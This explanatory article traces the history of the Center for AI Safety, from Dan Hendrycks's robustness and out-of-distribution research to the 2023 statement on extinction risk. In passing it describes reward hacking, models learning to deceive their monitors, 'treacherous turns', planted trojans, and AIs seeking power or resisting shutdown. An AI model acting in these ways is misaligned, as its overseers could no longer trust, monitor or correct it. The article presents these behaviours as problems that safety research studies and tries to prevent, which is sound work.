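# The Center for AI Safety: From Machine Learning Safety Research to Advocacy on Catastrophic Risk

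## What did "machine learning safety" mean before the Center for AI Safety existed?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit for research and education on the risks of artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. It is separate from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since 2023 the Center has organised public statements on the risk of human extinction from AI, set up a separate lobbying organisation, co-sponsored a California AI safety bill and, in late 2026, campaigned to slow AI development.

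Hendrycks came to advocacy from academic computer science. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, before he started the Center, according to TIME. Other researchers knew him for work such as a test of how badly image-recognition programs do on blurred or snowy photographs. Whether his aims changed when he became a campaigner depends on what they were when he was a researcher, and their usual name, "AI safety", was ambiguous well before 2022.

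### Two kinds of AI safety, and AI ethics

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data, whereas older programs followed rules written by hand. Machine learning safety, or ML safety, is research on making such systems reliable, easy to monitor and possible to control. It developed within academic machine learning and focused on accidents, meaning unintended harm of any size, from a wrong diagnosis to an overloaded power grid.

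Work on catastrophic risk, mainly the risk that AI could kill very many people or end human control, began earlier and elsewhere. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces its central idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one such task, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge added that the human race might not survive this. Institutions formed around the idea in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe advanced AI and only later to study the dangers of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

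In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It resists anyone who tries to stop it, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom bases the story on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. Instrumental convergence holds that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide public. Burden and colleagues criticise the arguments for treating the AI as something that always acts to maximise a fixed quantity, since human beings are evidence that intelligence does not require this. Work in this line was largely theoretical until about 2014, because nobody had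 a superintelligent system to experiment on.

Much of the discussion took place on web forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions helped form a community around existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members of that community used "AI safety" to mean their own subject. In the forum post *Alignment and safety part one*, one long-time member recalls writing in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI. A machine learning researcher could also use the term for more ordinary problems, such as robots that misbehave.

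The AI ethics camp has a third starting point. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes it as drawing on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and as concerned with harm that AI already does: discrimination, opaque decisions and a lack of accountability for them. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the institutions and historical inequities that the system reproduces, and ask whose interests the objective served. Some in the ethics camp object that talk of extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting now. Some engineers respond that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller found that the two camps seldom write papers together.

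If a program reads chest X-rays, for example, an accident-focused researcher wants to know whether it will warn users when a scan comes from an unfamiliar machine. An ethics researcher asks which patients the training data left out, who is harmed by the program's errors, and whom they can sue. A catastrophe-focused researcher may have little interest in the program unless the methods that make it trustworthy would also work on a far more capable system.

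The two kinds of safety research could meet on that last condition. The field can also be defined broadly enough to include everyone. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this view, an audit of a biased hiring tool would count. They find the view appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk.

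### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, did the most to set out the accident-focused agenda. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that bad design can produce in AI systems in real use. In an accident, the designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders, which the paper lists as neighbouring subjects along with privacy and fairness.

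"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design the fault lies and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Sometimes the objective itself is wrong. A robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase, which is an example of negative side effects. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera, which is reward hacking. In other cases the designer knows what the right behaviour is but cannot practically check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object, so it has to learn from few answers. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

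The remaining faults arise in the learning process. Safe exploration means that a robot experimenting with mopping techniques should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means that a robot trained in an office should also work well on a factory floor, or at least detect when it is not working well.

None of these problems has an obvious fix, and the paper shows why. Penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings would discourage side effects, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things. One could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but if the robot is holding a heavy box, doing nothing means dropping it. For each problem, the paper proposed experiments that a laboratory could run right away. To study oversight, for example, researchers could give a learning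 program its reward in only a random tenth of its attempts and see if it learned nearly as fast as it would with a reward every time.

Amodei and colleagues knew the catastrophe-focused literature and kept their distance from it. They wrote that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They listed the institutes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had founded under the heading "Futurist Community" and described the work of Yudkowsky's institute as more philosophical than their own. Roytburg and Miller nonetheless present the paper as the technical form of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. This is partly right. The vase example resembles the paperclip factory on a smaller scale, and one of the six, Paul Christiano, had support from a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a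 nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The six also expected their research to help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. But Roytburg and Miller's account fits the section on distributional shift poorly, because that section draws far more on statistics and econometrics than on any philosopher.

Another complaint is that the problems were not concrete enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them with real uses of AI and looks for what the original scheme does not cover in each case.

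### Recognising the unfamiliar

Four months after *Concrete Problems*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) published *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which studied how a classifier could detect that it had mislabeled an input or received an out-of-distribution one. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a letter of the alphabet given to a program trained on digits.

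A neural classifier ends by computing a raw score, or logit, for each label. A function called the softmax turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the logits raises the top probability to 87%. Because the exponential grows so quickly, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large probability, so a classifier can give a label a high probability without good reason. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

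They found that the number is still useful for ranking inputs, even though it shouldn't be read as the actual probability that the classifier is right. The highest probability tends to be too high on all inputs, but it tends to be lower on mistakes and unfamiliar inputs than on inputs that the classifier gets right. The method flags an input if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, and needs no further training.

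Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the method by the chance that a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen abnormal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the score was 95% when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of scenes from another collection. It was 90% even for the digit classifier and random noise. Where the difference was subtle, the method did much worse. It scored 61% at separating weblogs from news with a program that had learned to label parts of speech in newspaper text. Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a more elaborate detector, with an extra component that learns to reconstruct the input, which raised the average score on distorted speech from 80% to 97%. They offered the simple method as a baseline for others to beat. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and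 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credited their paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and still rated the baseline as nontrivial to surpass.

### ImageNet-C

The other paper dealt with familiar inputs that had been degraded. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. They corrupted the images in 15 ways: three sorts of visual noise, four sorts of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness and contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.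 Each corruption had five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. Much robustness research at the time dealt with adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to cause an error. ImageNet-C instead measures average performance on corruptions that no one has chosen to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they haven't seen.

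Some corruptions are harder than others, so raw error rates are not comparable. The scoring rule therefore divides by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

Corruption Error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Suppose a model mislabels 60% of images under zoom blur, averaged over the severities, and AlexNet mislabels 80% (AlexNet's actual figure was 79.8%). The model's Corruption Error for zoom blur is then 60/80, or 75%. The mean Corruption Error is the average of this figure across all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

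By this measure the field had made steady progress. ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, scored 76.7%. But a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on foggy ones too, even if it is just as sensitive to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative measure, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. If the model in the example mislabels 24% of clean images and AlexNet 44%, roughly the real figures for ResNet-50 and AlexNet, then blur adds 60 − 24 = 36 points to the model's error rate and 80 − 44 = 36 points to AlexNet's. The model's relative score is therefore 100%, the same as AlexNet's. ResNet-50's actual relative average was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

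This matters because it separates a safety property from general capabilities, a model's broad competence across tasks. The two were not wholly independent, since some robustness came simply from building bigger models. Adjusting the contrast of images beforehand lowered ResNet-50's mean Corruption Error only to 74.5%, while a much larger network of a newer design reached 62.2% and also improved on the relative measure.

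### The stated motives

Neither of these papers mentions human extinction or any other catastrophe. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote of "serious accidents", such as a medical model confidently making wrong diagnoses when it should refer the case to a doctor. They added, citing *Concrete Problems*, that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI safety. Hendrycks and Dietterich referred only to "safety-critical applications". In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), Hendrycks and his co-authors mentioned self-driving cars and medical screening, and found that a model's highest raw logit detected out-of-distribution inputs better than earlier methods on large sets of images. Amodei and colleagues did write of catastrophes, but their examples were a robot helicopter crashing and the many ways a program running a power grid could fail.

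Hendrycks's other well-known work from these years was about measuring general capabilities rather than about accidents. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, or MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), tested language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The largest model, GPT-3, got 43.9% right, where guessing gives 25%. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 competition problems, on which the models of the day scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. By 2024, AI had reached a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Hendrycks remarked in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. The MMLU paper also argued, however, that models would need to do well on its questions about law and morality if they were to share human values.

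According to the acknowledgements, the Future of Life Institute funded ImageNet-C, and by 2020 Hendrycks held fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Such grants are weak evidence of what he believed, since a student who wanted to make classifiers work on foggy images would also have had good reason to accept them. Hendrycks set out his own view of the field, under the name "ML safety", in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021.

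## Was the Center concerned with catastrophe from the start?

Hendrycks was writing about existential risk from AI at least a year and a half before the Center's public statement on extinction in May 2023. An existential risk, or x-risk, could wipe out humanity or permanently limit its prospects. But he deliberately kept the subject largely out of the paper that introduced his programme to machine learning researchers.

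### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared in September 2021, while Hendrycks was still a doctoral student. He wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. The paper defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events that do great damage.

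They divided the work into four areas. Robustness meant withstanding deliberate attacks as well as handling unusual inputs. A driverless car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign at a junction but ignore one on somebody's shirt. Monitoring meant noticing that something is wrong. It included detecting unfamiliar inputs, which Hendrycks had studied since 2016, and searching for functions hidden inside a model. An attacker might, for instance, train a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

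Alignment means giving a system the right objective and getting it to pursue that objective. One program got a high score in a boat-racing game without ever finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people use AI. Researchers in this area might apply machine learning to repair insecure software, or to forecast events for officials making decisions in a crisis.

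Hendrycks and his co-authors used examples from engineering to argue for starting safety work early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They also cited the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed unsafely to keep pace with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. They expected AI companies to face the same pressure. They thought regulation would not be enough, because strong rules almost always arrive after a catastrophe and companies may lobby against them. Researchers could help by making safety cheaper for companies and giving regulators ready-made solutions to require.

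Hendrycks and colleagues discussed larger dangers only briefly. In a passage on hidden capabilities, they wrote that an advanced system might learn to deceive the people monitoring it because deception helped it win their approval. They pointed to Volkswagen, whose cars evaded emissions tests, and to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they were being monitored. Elsewhere they mentioned that systems sometimes develop unintended goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking, which is Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, though they did not use the term.

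### The reasons that Hendrycks left out

A month later, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (2021), Hendrycks explained the omissions to readers who already took such risks seriously. He and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate academics. They had kept existential risks (x-risks) implicit, hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He added that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection reduces x-risk. He then connected each of the paper's problems to x-risk.

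| Problem | Reason in *Unsolved Problems* | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | A driverless car may misread an unusual stop sign | A powerful system in unfamiliar conditions could start pursuing the wrong goal |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need warning of hazards and misuse | It could reveal engineered microbes, deceptive AI and rogue AI |
| Honest outputs | People need to know when to trust a model and when to override it | Honesty would prevent many "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it can safely stop |
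| Cybersecurity | Attackers could take over AI systems through ordinary software | The spread of powerful models could be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

Hendrycks took this cautious approach because he thought the problems needed thousands of researchers. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety, and an agenda that concerned only AGI would never attract that many. He planned to win people over by offering interesting problems and making safety work prestigious, rather than by arguing about the philosophy of alignment. He also told the newsletter's readers to stop sneering at people who worked on problems with both near-term and long-term uses, and to welcome capable researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or internet forums.

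He treated ordinary accidents as a real concern. He wrote that machine learning systems would be unsafe if these problems stayed unsolved, and that researchers who would not deal with existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. But the newsletter shows that concern about catastrophe was among his motives before the Center existed.

It is less clear how far back the motive goes. Hendrycks said in the newsletter that he had begun brainstorming the paper's contents five years earlier, which would be around 2016. In 2022 he gave a fuller account. He said an adviser at college had suggested that he go into AI to reduce x-risk, and he chose this over a career in trading that would have let him give money away. He then spent a week on general capabilities to gain some freedom as a researcher, and turned to safety. These are recollections, and he offered them to people who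 would approve. His early papers are consistent with them, but someone interested only in reliable classifiers could have written the same papers.

### Existential risk in a research paper

By June 2022 Hendrycks was willing to put x-risk in a title. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, kept the four areas and tied them to a rough equation from the study of industrial hazards:

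Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical company can lower a plant's risk by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety works on all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika then divided the product by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a powerful AI, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk unlimited.

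They also borrowed a measure of reliability. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of "nines" is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Most products reach a point where further nines are not worth the cost. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so Hendrycks and Mazeika held that each additional nine remains valuable. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1% every year, civilisation would last 100 years on average. One more nine would cut the annual chance to 0.1% and raise the average to 1,000 years.

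This argument is a reason to think that years spent making classifiers slightly more dependable bear on human survival. It depends on the assumption that catastrophes occur at random and at a steady rate, which Hendrycks and Mazeika called simplistic. That assumption fits a power plant better than an AI that might wait for a good moment to act against its operators.

They described x-risk from AI as "often thought low probability", with some estimates in the single digits over the next century. Their theory also included regulation and public events. Following the economist Milton Friedman, they expected governments in a crisis to pick up whatever ideas were "lying around", and hoped that anomaly detection would by then be simple and reliable enough to write into law.

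### The rule against raising general capabilities

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts that Hendrycks wrote in 2022 with Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate, was more direct about existential risk. They explained in the fifth post that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems* "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They went through the research areas again, this time giving existential risk as the reason for studying them, and added some that the earlier paper had barely touched. One was power-averseness, or training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. Hendrycks and Woodside rated it highly because misaligned, power-seeking systems could permanently disempower humanity. They also included the objection that militaries would not want such a model.

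They began their case for recruiting mainstream researchers with the weaknesses of existing safety work. Much of it was still mathematical theory, which few people could contribute to and which had made little progress. Some company teams ran experiments, but their safety research was often hard to tell apart from work on better models. Academic machine learning had a good record of solving technical problems once somebody had defined a benchmark. If researchers could measure safety with benchmarks too, many of them could work on it at once.

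The plan could bring the feared systems closer, because thousands of new safety researchers might improve their scores simply by making models more intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors called such side effects "capabilities externalities". They asked researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to prefer methods that improved only safety.

Anomaly detection was their standard example. Image classifiers tend to get better at spotting unfamiliar pictures as they get more accurate on familiar ones. But if that trend held, even a perfectly accurate classifier would reach only about 88% on the measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel used. To do better, researchers need methods that improve detection directly.

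The rule excluded some popular work. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and an honest model asserts only what it believes. They recommended work on calibration and honesty, because raising accuracy just makes a model more capable. They had similar doubts about training language models on users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so an attempt to teach a model human values this way may mostly make it smarter.

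Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of other people were already building them, and that safety researchers had enough neglected problems to work on in the meantime. They also rejected the argument that a company with good intentions should race ahead of the rest, because they doubted that any company could keep a large lead.

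The rule is good evidence about motive. If accidents were all that mattered, a more accurate medical classifier would clearly improve safety, however its designers achieved it. Avoiding such gains makes most sense to someone who thinks that general capability is itself dangerous. A more ordinary justification is that safety researchers should add something that would not have happened anyway. ImageNet-C had separated robustness from accuracy in 2019 without mentioning catastrophe. The rule remains one of the guiding principles in the Center's *CAIS AI Safety Research*.

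### The founding and the first programmes

In an early hiring notice, co-founder Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, wrote that the Center's purpose was to "promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community", presumably meaning awareness of existential risk. The founders wanted most machine learning researchers to know the arguments for risks from AI, and a significant proportion of them to work on the problem. The notice appears to date from the Center's first year, since it lists research, competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programmes but no public advocacy. A year after its founding, the Center had more than a dozen employees, according to TIME.

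The early programmes fit this description. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022), a notice signed with forum usernames, invited undergraduates to a paid summer course in machine learning and safety. Students worked remotely, starting with public lectures from universities such as MIT before moving on to material by Hendrycks, and received $4,500 on completion. The organisers had planned nine weeks, but Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* gives the final length as ten. In August, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) offered the safety material to anyone with a background in machine learning.

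The Center also used prizes. One contest, SafeBench, offered up to $500,000 for ideas for safety benchmarks, according to Schellaert's *What's Happening in AI Evaluation (Before the End of the Year)* (2022). Another, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, challenged researchers to find trojans, hidden functions that an attacker can plant in a model. The Center also ran a seven-month fellowship for philosophers to study the risks of advanced AI, according to its *CAIS Field Building*. Because many academics could not afford experiments on large models, it set up a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free.

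At a workshop during the same NeurIPS conference, academics came closest to hearing outright what worried the Center. The organisers wrote in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* that they believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 to researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. To win the second sum, researchers had to engage with existing arguments about that risk or with strategies for reducing it.

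### A new aim or a new audience?

One reading of the Center's history is that it took an academic field that dealt with accidents and redirected it toward the risk of extinction. Another is that Hendrycks always wanted to prevent a catastrophe and only began to tell the public in 2023.

The idea of a redirected field explains why 2023 surprised people, but it dates the change too late. Someone who knew Hendrycks from ImageNet-C and *Unsolved Problems* had read mostly about fog, stop signs and aircraft, and only a little about deception and power-seeking. The idea also fits the workshop prizes fairly well, since the Center was paying researchers to connect their existing work with x-risk. But the workshop took place in 2022, and Hendrycks had laid out his recruiting strategy in 2021. If he had cared only about accidents until 2023, the newsletter would make no sense, and the rule about capabilities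 would be hard to explain.

The idea that Hendrycks's aim stayed constant is the better account of the period since 2021. It explains why the same four areas could be justified mainly by ordinary accidents in 2021 and by existential risk in 2022, and why Hendrycks chose his words to suit his audience. In 2022 the organisers of the scholars programme were already offering $20,000 for short, persuasive arguments for AI safety, to use with policymakers and technology executives as well as researchers.

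It is too simple as an account of what he did, because his method changed along with his audience. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, he and Woodside said public outreach could help, but warned against outreach so extreme that it turned researchers against safety. A public statement about extinction was a much bolder step than setting interesting problems. Regulation also became more important. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors had presented it mainly as something research could make easier. By the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) described research and regulation as equally necessary and had made advocacy one of its three lines of work.

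Hendrycks may also have become more worried. The single-digit estimates in his 2022 paper were other people's, and they covered the next century. In 2023 he told TIME that he expected an international AI arms race unless countries coordinated, and that such a race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. The figures measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that he had changed his mind, but he was no longer describing x-risk as a remote possibility that prudent scientists should consider.

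Hendrycks became more explicit about catastrophe in some places than in others. The Center for AI Safety's present home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", a milder phrase than the "x-risk" of the early hiring notice. On 28 May 2023, two days before the statement on extinction, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a summary by Hendrycks (2023). He introduced the same four areas by saying that safety matters more as machine learning systems become more capable and more integrated into society.

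## What was the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and how was it received?

On 30 May 2023 the Center took its case to the general public in a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by the time it appeared, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. The statement mentioned extinction explicitly, whereas in 2021 Hendrycks had kept existential risk implicit to avoid alienating academics.

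### How the sentence came about

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at the University of Cambridge. Hendrycks credited him in a tweet, according to a CNN report on WRAL TechWire, and Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated it. He said he was already worried about human extinction when he went to study in Montreal and hoped the experts had good reasons not to be, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field, the subject was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

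The Center wrote the statement, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that it went first to a few prominent experts and from there to several big AI companies, where some employees signed it. The experts included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely.

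According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aimed to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately worried about extinction might think hardly any colleagues shared the worry, and a public list of names would correct that. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". He called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

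The list of signatories would be effective only if many people signed, so the statement had to be short. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks or remedies, and that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) gives another reason, that people might object to small details in a longer text. Hendrycks hoped that policies would follow once people had thought more about the problem.

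In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The Center's one-sentence statement had even less nuance, as Meyer remarked, but it did not ask for a pause, so Altman could sign it alongside people who wanted one.

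### Who signed

The list of signatories grew after publication. By early June, the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. Later in 2023, TIME counted more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders. The Center's page now lists names without a total.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the statement's most eminent signatories. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and were the two most cited computer scientists. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the award with them, did not sign. Neither did any of Meta's leaders, though a few of its staff did. Signatories from outside computing included philosophers, climate scientists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes.

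The signatories also included people focused on catastrophic risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, but many others worked in ordinary machine learning. Ian Goodfellow had done early work on adversarial examples, and Cihang Xie studied how to defend models against them. Sharon Li was known for her work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the problem Hendrycks and Gimpel had worked on in 2016. Dawn Song was the most cited scholar in computer security, and Frank Hutter ran a machine learning group at Freiburg. A few people who worked on AI ethics also signed, including the head of Google's centre for responsible AI.

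*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had left superintelligent machines out of its discussion, but five of the six people who wrote it signed the statement: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and John Schulman. Their signatures showed that researchers who studied accidents could also be concerned about extinction. This does not mean that they regretted the paper's narrower focus, since some of them may have held both concerns all along.

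The signatures are good evidence that serious researchers were worried, but a poor guide to how many were, because people who disagreed did not sign. A survey gives a better estimate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

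It is also unclear what each signatory meant. The press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than saying both risks deserve priority. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed and then explained on his blog that he had focused more on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than on the word "extinction".

### The response from governments

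Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it, she said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be dealt with first. A few months earlier she had laughed at a question about extinction. In September the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her annual address.

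The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year, credits the statement with putting extinction "firmly within the Overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming eccentric. The statement probably helped, because politicians and journalists repeated the sentence itself, but it is hard to say how much. Other events may also have contributed: Hinton had resigned from Google that same month, the heads of the three companies had met President Biden, and Altman had asked the Senate to regulate AI. The newsletter also cites a new federal research plan, which mentioned existential risk, as a sign that the administration's tone had changed, but the White House had released that plan a week before the statement.

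### Did it serve the companies?

Critics soon asked why company heads would sign a warning about their own products. Meyer answered that the statement made the technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing that might limit their options. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made a similar argument about doomsday talk in general. It argued that if people imagine AI as an all-powerful machine, governments will compete to have it first, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that such talk allowed a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate.

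In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that if the signatories believed present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories did not believe this, the three argued, the threat was less urgent than the war in Ukraine or climate change.

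Hendrycks attributed a company's willingness to keep building something it feared to competitive pressure, which he told TIME was the largest risk factor. A company that stops alone gives up its place to a rival, and the danger remains. The Center's newsletter compared this to overfishing, where every boat has a reason to keep fishing although the whole fleet would gain by holding back. A company head could therefore sign sincerely and go on building, but one who signed for the publicity would offer the same excuse.

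Some evidence counts against the idea that the companies wanted only publicity. Altman had publicly supported a licensing system for makers of the largest models, which would have been a real constraint on OpenAI, though licences can also protect big companies from small competitors. The Center also criticised two companies whose executives had signed. In its newsletter a week after the statement, it faulted Microsoft's chief executive for celebrating an AI race while the company's chatbot threatened users, and OpenAI for letting ChatGPT send emails and make purchases only days after one of the company's safety leads had warned against rushing to connect language models to everything.

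The complaint about motives doesn't apply to the hundreds of professors who signed and had no AI product to sell. It is stronger as a criticism of the text, which made no demands, so signing it couldn't show which companies would give something up. A law such as California's SB 1047, which the Center co-sponsored the next year, would be a harder test.

### What "extinction" left out

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Neither explained how AI might kill everyone. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan asked why the Center had singled out extinction when its preamble mentioned a broad range of important and urgent risks.

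Hendrycks argued that preparing for AI was urgent because institutions take time to build. In the press release, he said that few members of the public had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to prepare for AI. Someone could think current systems harmless and still want rules in place before more advanced ones arrive. People disagreed about how soon that would be. Hinton had recently abandoned his view that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

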